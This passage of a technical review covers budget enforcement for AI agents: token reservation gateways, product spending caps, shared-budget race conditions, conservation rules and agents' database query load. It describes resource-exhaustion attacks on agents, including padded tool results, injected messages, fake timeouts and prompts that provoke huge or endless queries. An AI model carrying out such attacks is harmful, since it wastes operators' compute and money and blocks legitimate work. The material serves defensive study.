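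The calibration rule doesn't seem to fit all of the paper's data. The position in step 4 can't be higher than n, so the rule needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five task sets has only three. The rule also treats any task the agent fails to complete as infinitely demanding. In banking, with 58 training tasks, two failures would make the allotment infinite, and the baseline agent failed 55% of the banking tasks in the final test. The paper reports results for both sets but doesn't explain where their allotments came from. Perhaps the researchers calibrated only on successful runs.

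Using one figure for all nodes also gives the small ones more tokens than they need. If most nodes need 20,000 tokens and a few need 80,000, every node gets at least 80,000, and an attacker can waste the extra tokens at the smaller nodes.

### Four steps for every call

All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, which handles each one in four steps.

- **Reservation.** The gateway counts the tokens in the complete request and adds a margin for counting errors and the maximum output, which was 16,000 tokens for one of the tested models and 32,000 for the other. It moves this amount from the node's account to a list of pending calls, or refuses the call if the account is too low.
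- **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to send the call, then sends it. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the provider processed the call, the reservation stays pending and the gateway doesn't automatically send the call again.
- **Settlement.** When the usage record arrives, the gateway books the actual use and returns the rest to the account. It does this for failed calls too.
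- **Release.** The agent receives the result only after the host has checked any side effects, such as a change to an order.

Tool calls use no tokens themselves, so they need separate limits. BA-Agent allows 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per run. It allows two minutes per tool call and 35 minutes in total, and limits the size of tool results. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* also recommends a separate cap on tool calls.

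### Why the run stays under its cap

Let H be the cap for the whole run, S the tokens spent, P the tokens reserved for pending calls, and A the unspent tokens in all accounts together. At the start, A equals H, and the other two are zero. A reservation moves q tokens from A to P. Settlement removes those q tokens from P, adds the actual use c to S, and returns q − c to A. Neither step changes the sum, so at every moment

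S + P + A = H.

The gateway never reserves more than an account holds. If in addition every call satisfies

0 ≤ c ≤ q,

then settlement never takes anything out of A, and neither A nor P can fall below zero. It follows that

S = H − P − A ≤ H.

The result holds if c ≤ q for every call, regardless of how many calls the agent makes, what the tools return or whether the model follows instructions. This condition requires a correct count of the input and a provider that enforces the maximum output. If a call exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the run, but the excess tokens have already been used.

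This bound is in tokens, not money, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The same ledger works in dollars if each reservation uses the highest price that could apply. Fees for outside services would then need their own reservations.

### A recovery pool that nobody can refill

BA-Agent sets aside 10% of H for recovery, to make it harder for an attacker to stop the work by using up a node's tokens. The host can use this pool when a node has used up its allotment, when a tool fails temporarily, or when the gateway detects a loop, such as identical calls or repeated errors with no change in the business's records.

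The host suspends ordinary work, settles the pending calls and finds out which actions took effect. It then builds a new context from verified facts, without the withheld tool text, and the agent retries the node with tokens from the pool. If the host can't establish whether an action such as a refund went through, it doesn't repeat the action.

A run gets at most three recovery attempts across all its nodes, and nothing adds tokens to the pool. Without these limits, an attacker could keep the agent running by causing a failure whenever it was about to run out of tokens. The pool is part of H, so recovery doesn't raise the limit on the run.

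### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested BA-Agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. They used 354 tasks to calibrate the allotments, 88 to choose settings and 127 for the final test. The test tasks included 45 in telecoms, 39 in retail, 20 each in airlines and banking, and three in a small mock set. The models were Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline agent had the same task graph and tools but no token budgets, certificates, gateway or recovery.

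Without an attack, the defence made little difference. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek, BA-Agent completed 86% and used 137,400 tokens per task, while the baseline completed 83% and used 139,300. The number of tasks completed never differed by more than three in any domain, but token use varied more. With Qwen, BA-Agent used 9% more tokens than the baseline in telecoms and 20% fewer in banking.

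The researchers then simulated three attacks, each at four strengths. They inserted one to four extra messages of about 131,000 characters, padded one tool result with between 66,000 and 524,000 characters, or replaced one to four tool calls with false timeout errors. The table shows Qwen's results at the highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, BA-Agent | Task success, BA-Agent minus baseline |
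|---|---|---|---|
| Four extra messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One padded result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

BA-Agent also reduced DeepSeek's token use, from about 720,000 to 186,000 for the padded result, from 221,000 to 189,000 for the extra messages, and from 180,000 to 165,000 for the timeouts. BA-Agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline at the highest strength of each attack.

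The padded result is the clearest success, but it doesn't show that reservation was responsible. A limit on the size of tool results could have removed most of the padding, and the paper doesn't test that limit separately. Because the baseline had no budget, the experiments can't show whether reserving tokens works better than counting them after each call. The proof above is the better argument for reservation. Chen and colleagues don't report the value of H, so it is unclear how close any run came to its cap.

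The other two attacks were fairly mild. The four extra messages contain as much text in total as the largest padded result, but they raised the baseline's use by only 95,000 tokens, compared with 733,000 for the padded result. The model must have reread them far less often, so this test is weak evidence about padding that a host keeps for the rest of a long run. A cap matters most when a broken tool keeps failing indefinitely, but the false timeouts stopped after four at most.

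Recovery greatly affected how many tasks the agent finished. These figures are for Qwen and combine all four strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Nodes completed after recovery | Share of recovery pool used | Task success with recovery | Task success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra messages | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Padded result | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
| False timeouts | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

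An agent with node budgets but no recovery would therefore fail most attacked tasks. Even with recovery, the four extra messages reduced Qwen's success rate to 43%, compared with 57% for the baseline, so an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from completing its task may succeed more often against the defended agent.

Chen and colleagues also aim to avoid false interruptions, where the host stops an agent that is working normally, but they don't report how often these occurred. The nearly unchanged success rate on ordinary tasks suggests that false interruptions were rare or that recovery repaired most of them. A count of recovery attempts in runs without an attack would have shown which.

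### Tasks that suit this method

BA-Agent can handle an exchange of shoes because the steps are known and the shop's database shows whether the exchange was made. No such record shows whether an agent has found out why sales fell. Nobody can list the subtasks of "improve this codebase" in advance, but tests could serve as the condition for some coding tasks, as they could for a budget tied to progress.

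Each new type of task also needs a graph, a condition for every node and a connection to records the host can trust. Changing the model requires new training runs, because Chen and colleagues calibrated each combination of model and domain separately. This may be worthwhile for a company that handles thousands of similar customer requests, but hardly for a developer who gives an agent a different job each day.

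Reservation doesn't need the graph, because the proof uses only the cap for the run and the condition that no call exceeds its reservation. For an open-ended task, a host can reserve tokens for every call from a single budget and never exceed that budget. But the host loses the limit on how much an attacker can waste in one subtask, and the verified facts from which to restart after a failure.

### Caps in deployed products

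Several products already cap what an agent uses, though not all of them reserve tokens before each call. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes the dollar cap on hosted sessions mentioned earlier. LiteLLM, a gateway for calls to many model providers, can cap single sessions (*Agent Iteration Budgets*) and supports budgets for access keys, users and teams (*Budgets, Rate Limits*). Microsoft's TokenOps is code that developers wrap around an agent's calls. OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` parameter, documented in *Create a model response*, limits tool calls.

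| Cap | What it counts | What it checks, and when | At the limit | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, session | List price of tokens, web searches and running time | Past spending, before each model call | Session pauses | One model call per thread |
| LiteLLM, session | Model calls and their cost | Past calls and spending, before each call | Error message | Cost of the last call, or of several if they run at once |
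| LiteLLM, key or team | Cost of all calls under the key or team | Largest possible cost, before each call | Refuses the call | None if the estimate is high enough |
| TokenOps | Cost of the model calls in a run | Largest possible cost, before each call | Shortens the response or halts the run | Spending by other processes that the local count has missed |
| OpenAI, tool calls | Calls to built-in tools in one response | Number of calls, during the response | Ignores further requests | None, according to the documentation |

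In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) shows an Anthropic session in which an agent had ten cents to write a report on a software market. The agent made 11 tool calls, and the session paused at 12 cents. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. The session had exceeded its original cap by 20%, and Anthropic recommends leaving room for one extra request.

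A paused session keeps its files and history. It still accepts the results of tool calls already under way, but rejects new messages until someone raises or removes the cap. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a similar rule for agents built with its Copilot software, in which a user must decide whether a session continues after it has used up its credits. Pausing is less wasteful than stopping if a person sees the pause notice and doesn't just approve every increase.

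Anthropic's cap applies to each session separately. If a developer schedules an agent to start a new session every hour with a $20 cap, the agent can spend $480 a day without exceeding any session's cap.

LiteLLM's session cap has a similar gap. In the documentation's example, a session with a $5 limit stops at $5.0032. But the counters expire after an hour by default. If that hour runs from the first call, the slow loop described earlier, which makes one 5-cent attempt a minute, spends only $3 before its counter resets, so it never reaches the limit. A 25-call limit would stop the loop after 25 minutes, but it could resume every hour and still spend $30 a day. Developers can set a longer expiry time. They also need to keep the session's identifier out of the agent's control, because the caller supplies it with each request and a new identifier starts a new count.

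Budgets for keys and teams are stricter, because LiteLLM reserves each call's largest possible cost by default and settles afterwards. A developer who wants a strict cap on a run could therefore create a separate key for it. But LiteLLM can't estimate the cost of a batch job, in which the prompts are in a separate file, or of some image and audio calls. It also doesn't enforce these budgets without a database. It keeps its running totals in a fast store, which may contain an old, lower total after a restart. The `fail_closed_budget_enforcement` setting makes LiteLLM check the database as well and refuse calls when it can't verify the spending. Models with a listed price of zero remain available after the budget runs out, so a dollar budget doesn't limit computation on a company's own machines.

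Microsoft argues that gateways are wrong to track usage by key, because one run may use several keys, providers and programs. Its comparison lists LiteLLM's limits per request, project and user, but omits LiteLLM's session caps. TokenOps labels every call with its run's identifier and records all calls in one ledger. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with the information it already has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the maximum output or halts the run. Only an operator can resume a halted run.

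Lowering the maximum output would allow the fifth call in the ledger with a cap of 33,000 tokens. With 11,000 tokens left, the host would limit the response to 1,000 and receive an answer of 500. BA-Agent doesn't allow a lower maximum output when it sets a node's budget, perhaps because a response cut off in the middle can be useless.

By default, TokenOps reads spending from a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after each call. The local copy can be out of date when a run uses several processes. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay. Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials and reports that, compared with agents that had no cost control, it lowered the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The trials didn't measure whether the answers were correct, which is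 a concern when the software switches to a cheaper model.

OpenAI's limit is the only one of the five that caps tool calls directly. It caps the total number of calls to built-in tools, such as web search, within one response. An agent that requests ten responses with a limit of five can still make 50 calls, and the limit doesn't apply to tools that the developer's own host runs. The limit also may not always work. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports setting it to five for deep-research models and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. That is one unconfirmed report, but a host can easily count the searches in each response and raise an alarm if they exceed the limit.

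Developers can also combine caps. In an example from Docker, an agent is limited to 3 cents, 8,000 tokens and one minute, and the run stops when it reaches any of these limits.

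## Sharing one budget among several agents

A host that checks the balance before every call can still exceed its cap if several agents draw on the same balance at once. Suppose a research task has $10 left, and two agents working in parallel each want to buy data for $6. If the host checks the balance for both agents before either pays, it will approve both purchases, which total $12.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance | Money spent |
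|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $10, enough for $6 | | $10 | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads $10, enough for $6 | $10 | $0 |
| 3 | Pays $6 | Pays $6 | $10 | $12 |
| 4 | Records $10 − $6 | | $4 | $12 |
| 5 | | Records $10 − $6 | $4 | $12 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, but neither included the other purchase. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order of the steps. The task has overspent by $2, and the recorded balance of $4 would let a third agent spend more. If ten agents had read the balance before anyone updated it, they could have spent $60.

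Such races are likely with language models because a call can take many seconds, and the balance is out of date until the call finishes. They can happen even on one computer. A Python program that runs agents concurrently can switch to another agent whenever one is waiting for a reply, so all of them can pass the check before the first reply arrives.

One remedy is to combine the check and the deduction into a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Programs usually do this with a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. Agent A takes the lock, reserves $6 and releases the lock before it pays. Agent B then finds only $4 and has to wait or give up. Another remedy is to divide the money in advance, so no two agents share a balance.

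### The conservation rule

In Agent Contracts, a framework by Ye and Tan, an agent that delegates work issues a contract to each worker, and the workers' combined allotments may not exceed the delegating agent's budget. Ye and Tan call this rule a conservation law. It applies to each resource separately, so a surplus of tokens can't make up for a shortage of web searches.

The parent also uses resources itself, for example to plan the work and combine the results. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, include this explicitly. If u is the parent's own use, b₁ to bₖ are the workers' allotments and B is the parent's budget, then

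u + b₁ + ... + bₖ ≤ B.

A parent with 100,000 tokens that needs 30,000 for its own work can hand out at most 70,000. Workers may delegate further under the same rule. If every agent respects its allotment, the whole group stays within the original budget however many levels there are. A worker with no helpers uses at most its allotment. If a parent uses u itself and gives its workers allotments b₁, ..., bₖ, the total is at most u + b₁ + ... + bₖ, which is within the parent's budget B. The same argument applies at each level up to the top.

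A contract in this framework has seven parts. Three of them describe the input, the required output and the conditions for success. The other four matter for resources:

- the budget for each resource;
- the tools the agent may use;
- the start time and maximum duration;
- the conditions that end the contract, such as a cancellation or the exhaustion of any one resource.

Every contract ends in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. Reaching any of these states signals that the parent can take back the worker's unused budget.

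Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve. The parent can divide the rest equally, by negotiation with the workers, or in proportion to each task's expected difficulty. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and tasks weighted 3, 2 and 1 for difficulty, the workers get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first worker finishes after using 25,000, its remaining 20,000 go into the reserve, and the parent can give them to a worker that needs more.

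The shared budget is guaranteed to hold only if every agent stays within its allotment. The monitor that Ye and Tan describe intervenes only after each action, by which time an agent can already have exceeded its allotment, so a strict limit also requires reserving part of the budget before each action.

### Four experiments with contracts

Ye and Tan tested the framework with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Their best-known result, a 90% reduction in tokens, comes from a pair of agents working on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and the other tested it and approved it or returned it for revision. Under a contract, the pair was limited to 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds of revision, and was shown how much remained. Without one, it had up to six rounds, no token limit and no information about its budget.

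| Average per problem | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token cap can't have caused this reduction. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run under a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the cap of 50,000. The reduction must come from the limits on rounds and calls, the budget messages, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

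The average also exaggerates the saving on a typical problem. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs must account for much of the total. A limit is meant to cut off such runs, but a developer whose agents rarely get stuck should expect to save less than 90%. The pair also solved five fewer problems under a contract. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

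A second experiment applied the conservation rule itself to three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter, which shared 100,000 tokens on each of 50 topics. Their allotments never added up to more than the budget, as one would expect when software checks the sum before issuing them. In one run, however, an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The count of zero violations refers to allotments, so it doesn't rule out overruns like this one.

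The quality of the reports varied much less with contracts (a standard deviation of 1.75 points, compared with 9.07 without them). Most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, the variance without contracts was only 1.4 times the variance with them.

The other two experiments used single agents. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. Agents without extended reasoning and with a 30-second limit solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. Both differences are 16 percentage points, so the time limit may matter more here than the amount of reasoning.

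In the last experiment, agents wrote public statements for 24 crises. A quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% without a measurable loss of quality. One agent without these limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

### A budget that the program cannot copy

A conservation rule holds only if the program applies it correctly. If a budget is stored as an ordinary number, a programmer can easily give the same $10 to two agents by mistake. Khan's library uses a feature of the programming language Rust to prevent this.

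Rust's compiler, which translates the source code into a runnable program, keeps track of which part of the code owns each value. When one part hands a value to another, the old name for it becomes invalid. Numbers are an exception, because Rust copies them freely. Khan therefore wraps the number in a type called `Budget`, which has no copy function, and provides three main operations:

- **Spend** takes a budget and returns a smaller one, along with a receipt for the amount reserved.
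- **Split** takes a budget and returns two that add up to it.
- **Merge** takes two budgets and returns one with their sum.

Each operation uses up the budget it receives. If a programmer splits a parent's budget between two workers and a later line spends from the parent's budget, the program does not compile. The compiler also rejects code that copies a budget or gives the same one to two workers.

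Types like this, whose values a program can use at most once, are called affine. If the program never uses a budget, the money goes unspent. Only specially authorised code can create a new budget, because an agent that could create its own would have no limit.

The library, not the type, enforces the spending cap by reserving each call's estimated maximum cost. The type protects the bookkeeping that these reservations depend on.

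### Three agents and a budget for two calls

Khan tested the race with three agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The host's estimate was 0.031 cents per call. Each call actually cost 0.023 cents, so a budget of 0.060 cents was enough for two calls but not for three. He ran each version 30 times. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

| Version | Budget | Agents allowed to call | Spent | Runs over budget |
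|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split among the agents | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split among the agents | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The version without a lock exceeded the budget every time, and the three guarded designs never did. The 30 repetitions add little evidence, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time. The result is convincing without them, since all three agents saw a balance of 60 and three calls at 23 each total 69.

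In the locked Python version, the first agent reserved 31, which left 29, too little for either of the other two to start. After the first call the balance rose to 37, so a host that made agents wait instead of refusing them could have run a second call. Dividing a budget makes it safe to share, but it can leave every part too small to use. Splitting the budget of 60 gave each agent 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start, although the full budget was enough for two calls.

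The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. Khan used a much shorter prompt there, and each call cost only 1. Three calls would have cost 3 even without a lock, so the row shows that the lock admitted one agent at a time, but not that it prevented an overrun.

Khan also varied the budget and found that the unguarded version overspent exactly when three calls cost more than the budget. A developer who tests such a program with a generous budget would therefore never notice the fault.

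### What the type adds to a lock

A Python program with a correct lock prevents the overrun as well as the Rust library does. For a single agent, Khan's tests found that even a four-line Python counter with the same estimate did as well, and that Agent Contracts did too, at a cap of 2 cents, when he used it to refuse calls in advance.

The Rust type keeps the faulty version from compiling, so the programmer learns of the mistake before the program makes any calls. Khan translated the race into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. In Python, the programmer has to remember the lock wherever the program uses the balance, and a single omission brings the race back.

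This protection applies only where developers use the type. None of the 21 frameworks and related projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and his Python version of the library can detect a reused budget only while the program runs. Code that turns off Rust's safety checks could also forge a budget, and a typical agent project includes more than a hundred outside packages that might contain such code.

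Khan connected the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, with about 40 lines of code. Four agents shared a budget of 5 cents and together spent 4.0 cents. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the budget was available first come, first served. A shared pool limits total spending but, unlike a divided budget, doesn't guarantee any agent a fair share.

### The price of a safe estimate

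The cap holds only if the estimate before each call is never too low. By default, Khan's library estimates the input from its length in bytes, adds a safety margin and assumes the output will be as long as allowed. For Anthropic's models, the margin doubles the estimate because, without it, the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 for requests with complicated tool descriptions.

As a result, the library typically reserves four to six times what a call costs. Khan compared this default with two alternatives.

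| Method | Reserved amount as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes with a fixed margin | 2.5 (median), 6.2 (mean) | Negligible |
| Margin that adapts to earlier calls | 2.1 (median) | Negligible |
| Exact count with the provider's tokenizer | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The library returns the unused part of the reservation after each call, so the user doesn't pay four to six times as much. But the reserved money isn't available during the call, which limits how many agents can work at once. Suppose a group has $1, and each call costs 10 cents but reserves 50. Only two agents can make calls at the same time. Even one agent working alone would have to stop after six calls, because the remaining 40 cents wouldn't cover the next reservation.

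An exact count would allow more parallel calls and leave less money unused, but delaying every call by a second adds up over a long run. The exact count is probably worthwhile for expensive calls and for the last few before the cap, when a cautious estimate would stop the work too early.

The amount of unused money that the ledger returns also has to be correct. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the actual cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded a 2-cent cap. The average excess across all sessions was 13.9%. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%. A ledger that never returns unused money would not have this problem, but it would refuse calls much sooner.

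### Hidden reasoning tokens

Providers bill for the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but may not return it. Khan reports that this hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the maximum output length in the request doesn't always limit it. A call can then cost more than the host reserved for it, so the proof that reservation keeps a run under its cap fails.

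For example, a host might reserve 4,000 output tokens, or 8 cents, for a call to a model with the output price of Claude Opus 5.5. If the visible answer has 500 tokens and the hidden reasoning is 50 times as long, the provider bills for 25,500 tokens, or 51 cents. The host finds out only when the usage record arrives, so if ten agents make such calls at once, they can exceed their reservations by more than $4 before any of the excess appears in the ledger.

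Khan recommends limiting reasoning through the provider's settings and reserving that amount as well. A limit in tokens gives the host a number to reserve, but a setting such as "low effort" doesn't. If the provider's maximum output length includes reasoning, the ordinary reservation is enough. The developer has to check this for each model, since the same host may be safe with one and not with another.

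### Checking the whole plan before the first call

If the set of agents is known in advance, the host can check all the allotments before it spends anything. Talluri and colleagues do this in a system that writes and repairs code. The host represents the plan as a graph, with agents as nodes and delegations as links. It then checks the graph in one pass and rejects the plan if any agent has allotted more than its own budget to the agents it delegates to.

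Each budget in their system has six entries. Their example is a parent that delegates to a researcher, a coder and a tester.

| | Rounds | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Tester | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Workers together | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |
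| Parent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |

The workers' allotments fit within the parent's budget, but they take up all of its rounds, calls and retries. Under the rule that includes the parent's own use, the parent couldn't make any calls to combine the results, even though 340,000 tokens would be left. A host could detect this by checking the full rule before the run starts. If it checks only during the run, it might not detect the problem until the workers have finished.

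Agent Contracts also checks the allotments when the parent issues them, so it differs less from the newer method than the authors suggest when they argue that it enforces conservation only at runtime. The newer method adds a check of every level before any model call. This check takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents and links.

The check can't replace a cap during the run, because the proof assumes that each agent stops at its allotment. The proof also assumes that the amount of the budget each tool call uses is known exactly. If the amounts vary, the method can guarantee only the expected total. If an agent creates new helpers during the run, the graph changes and the host has to check it again with the remaining budget. Talluri and colleagues have timed the method but have left full tests on real software repairs for later.

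### When a reply comes late

A lock or a Rust type works only within one program. When agents run on different computers, one can lose contact while it is using its share of the budget.

Suppose a parent has $10 and gives $4 to agent A. Agent A sends a $4 payment, but the confirmation gets lost. After a minute without hearing from A, the parent assumes it has crashed, takes back the $4 and gives all $10 to agent B. If A's payment goes through and B spends its full allotment, the total spent is $14, even though the parent's books never showed more than $10 allotted at a time.

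A longer timeout doesn't solve this. The parent can't tell whether the payment request never arrived or only the reply is missing, because it sees the same silence in both cases. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, therefore propose that silence should never release money. Every dollar is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = total issued.

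Money is in transit while it moves from one agent's records to another's. Before a payment, the agent reserves the largest amount it could cost. Just before sending the request, the agent moves that money into quarantine, and it stays there until someone can prove what happened to the payment. If the agent sent the request first and then crashed, the payment could go through with no money set aside for it.

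This is how the example works out under the protocol. Each row adds up to $10.

| Event | Parent has | A has | B has | Quarantined | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent receives the budget | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Parent gives $4 to A | $6 | $4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A sends the $4 payment | $6 | $0 | $0 | $4 | $0 |
| A minute passes without a reply | $6 | $0 | $0 | $4 | $0 |
| Parent gives B all it has | $0 | $0 | $6 | $4 | $0 |
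| B spends everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4 | $6 |
| A's payment turns out to have gone through | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

If a signed receipt shows that A's payment cost only $3, the remaining dollar becomes available again. If the payment never happened, the agents can recover the full $4 only with proof that it can't happen later.

That proof comes from the gateway that all payments pass through. Each allotment carries a version number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch. To reclaim A's money, the parent's side raises the number, and the gateway then refuses any new request with the old one. But the gateway may have accepted A's payment before the change, so the $4 can fund something else only after the gateway also certifies that it never accepted that payment.

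Each payment has a fixed key, which stays the same when the payment is retried. If the gateway receives the same key twice, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the amount or recipient has changed, it rejects the request.

The protocol also prevents agents from counting the same money twice when branches of the work merge. If two agents pass their results to a reviewer and each reports the same $4 as unspent, the reviewer can't treat it as $8. It can combine two allotments only if they have no money in common, and the original allotments then cease to exist.

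### What the protocol gives up

Preventing overspending can make some of the money unusable. If the gateway in the example never answers, B can spend only $6, and the other $4 stays in quarantine or an administrator writes it off as forfeited. If the network splits, the agents on each side can spend only what they already hold. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this trade-off entirely. If two agents can't communicate and both are free to spend the same undivided dollar, both might spend it.

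The protocol also requires a lot from outside services. Every payment has to pass through the gateway, which needs to enforce a maximum charge, recognise repeated requests and report reliably on past ones. If a service issues receipts but can't recognise a repeated request, the agents may never recover money from an uncertain call. If the only evidence of cost is the agent's own report, the accounts may balance even though the recorded charges are wrong.

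Zhu and Wang tested the design by having software explore the possible sequences of events in a small model of it. They also crashed two programs that shared a database, timing the crashes to make errors likely. Spending stayed within the budget in all the cases they ran, and the tests caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They didn't test the design with live language models or in a commercial system.

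When model calls cost only a few cents, a host can get the same safety more simply by counting a call's full budget as spent if the reply is lost. It needs the rest of the protocol only if the unspent amounts are large enough to be worth recovering.

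## Agents that query databases

A single tool call can send a query that uses only a few tokens but keeps the database busy for hours and delays everyone else who uses it. Agents also send many small queries, whose load adds up.

### Why agents send so many queries

Unlike an analyst who uses a database every day, an agent usually doesn't know which tables matter or how they record data, so it finds out by querying. It might list the tables, look at a few rows, and learn from an empty result that the state column contains "California" and not "CA". Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, call this "agentic speculation". They recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two databases. On average, a run sent 12.7 queries in SQL, the standard language for database queries. About seven explored tables and columns, four tried out part of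 the answer, and one attempted the whole answer.

Much of this work is repetitive. In another test, GPT-4o-mini independently answered each question in a benchmark 50 times. Liu and colleagues broke the resulting queries down into steps, such as scanning a table or joining two tables, and found that distinct steps were often less than 10% to 20% of the total. A database that detected the repeats could skip most of those steps. Agents with different tasks would overlap less, however, because their queries would be less similar than 50 attempts at the same question.

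Newer models send about as many queries as models from 2025 or earlier. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 questions that each involve at least two databases. The agents averaged 9 to 10 database queries per question, and Claude averaged 38.5 on its hardest one. The true numbers are probably higher, because an agent can put several queries into one Python program, as GPT-5.5 typically did.

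The agents rarely made calls in parallel, but Gemini sent as many as 100 in a single turn, which a step limit would count as one step. The host cut off each call after ten minutes, so 100 slow database queries could have used almost 17 hours of database time. Giurgiu and Nidd (2025), in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, argue that hundreds of small simultaneous queries can also compete for access to the database's catalogue of its tables, though they don't measure this.

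### Helping the agent ask less

Agents send fewer queries if they know more at the start. When Liu and colleagues added hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average number of queries fell from 12.7 to 10.4. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a description of the databases and their tables reduced tool calls by 23% to 28% and raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues propose that the database should guide the agent. The agent would send each group of queries with a "brief", a note in ordinary language about what it is trying to find out and how exact the answer must be. The database could then point out a related table or explain why a result is empty. Before running a query that needs a lot of computation, it could estimate how much and suggest a narrower query, such as one that covers only California instead of the United States.

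An agent could also answer approximately by querying a sample. A random 1% sample of a table with 30 million rows contains 300,000 rows, enough to estimate the share of customers with some property to within about 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The same sample would be nearly useless for finding a single faulty transaction.

The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has tested the complete design. It notes that an overly rough answer may lead to follow-up queries that use more computation than an exact answer would have. The steering is only advice, like the budget messages described earlier, so the database still needs enforced limits.

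### One query with 900 trillion comparisons

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an agent that analyses data can use excessive resources without breaking any rule. In the most extreme example, a user asks the agent to "compare every customer against every similar customer" in a table of 30 million customers. The agent translates this into a single query containing a self-join, which matches the rows of a table with other rows of the same table.

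If the user had asked for customers with the same phone number, the database could group customers by number and compare only those within a group. "Similar" may not provide any such groups. The database then has to check every row against every row:

30,000,000 × 30,000,000 = 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

At 100 million comparisons a second, the full set of about 900 trillion comparisons would take 104 days. If one pair in a million counts as similar, the result has 900 million rows. Checking each pair only once halves the number of comparisons. The SQL is valid, and the user may well have permission to read every row. An honest analyst could make the same request without realising how much computation it requires.

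### Loops and chains of cheap queries

Queries that each take little compute become a problem when the agent has no reason to stop running them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a defect rate in both SQL and Python and wants the results to match. There are 37 defects in 1,000 items. SQL can drop the decimals when it divides whole numbers, so the database returns 0, while Python returns 0.037. An agent that doesn't recognise this may keep rerunning both calculations to explain the discrepancy.

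In another example, the user asks for every transaction that may need review and tells the agent to "keep refining until none is missed". In each round, the agent loosens a threshold and joins another table. The agent can never establish that it has found every such transaction, so the task has no natural end.

### How often the attacks worked

Wang and colleagues tested four techniques of this kind on four open-source agents and two commercial services, usually with 25 attacks per technique. They counted an attack as successful if it used more than five times the tokens or time of an ordinary task on the same database. These tests were part of a larger study of 3,075 tests that also covered data theft and false answers.

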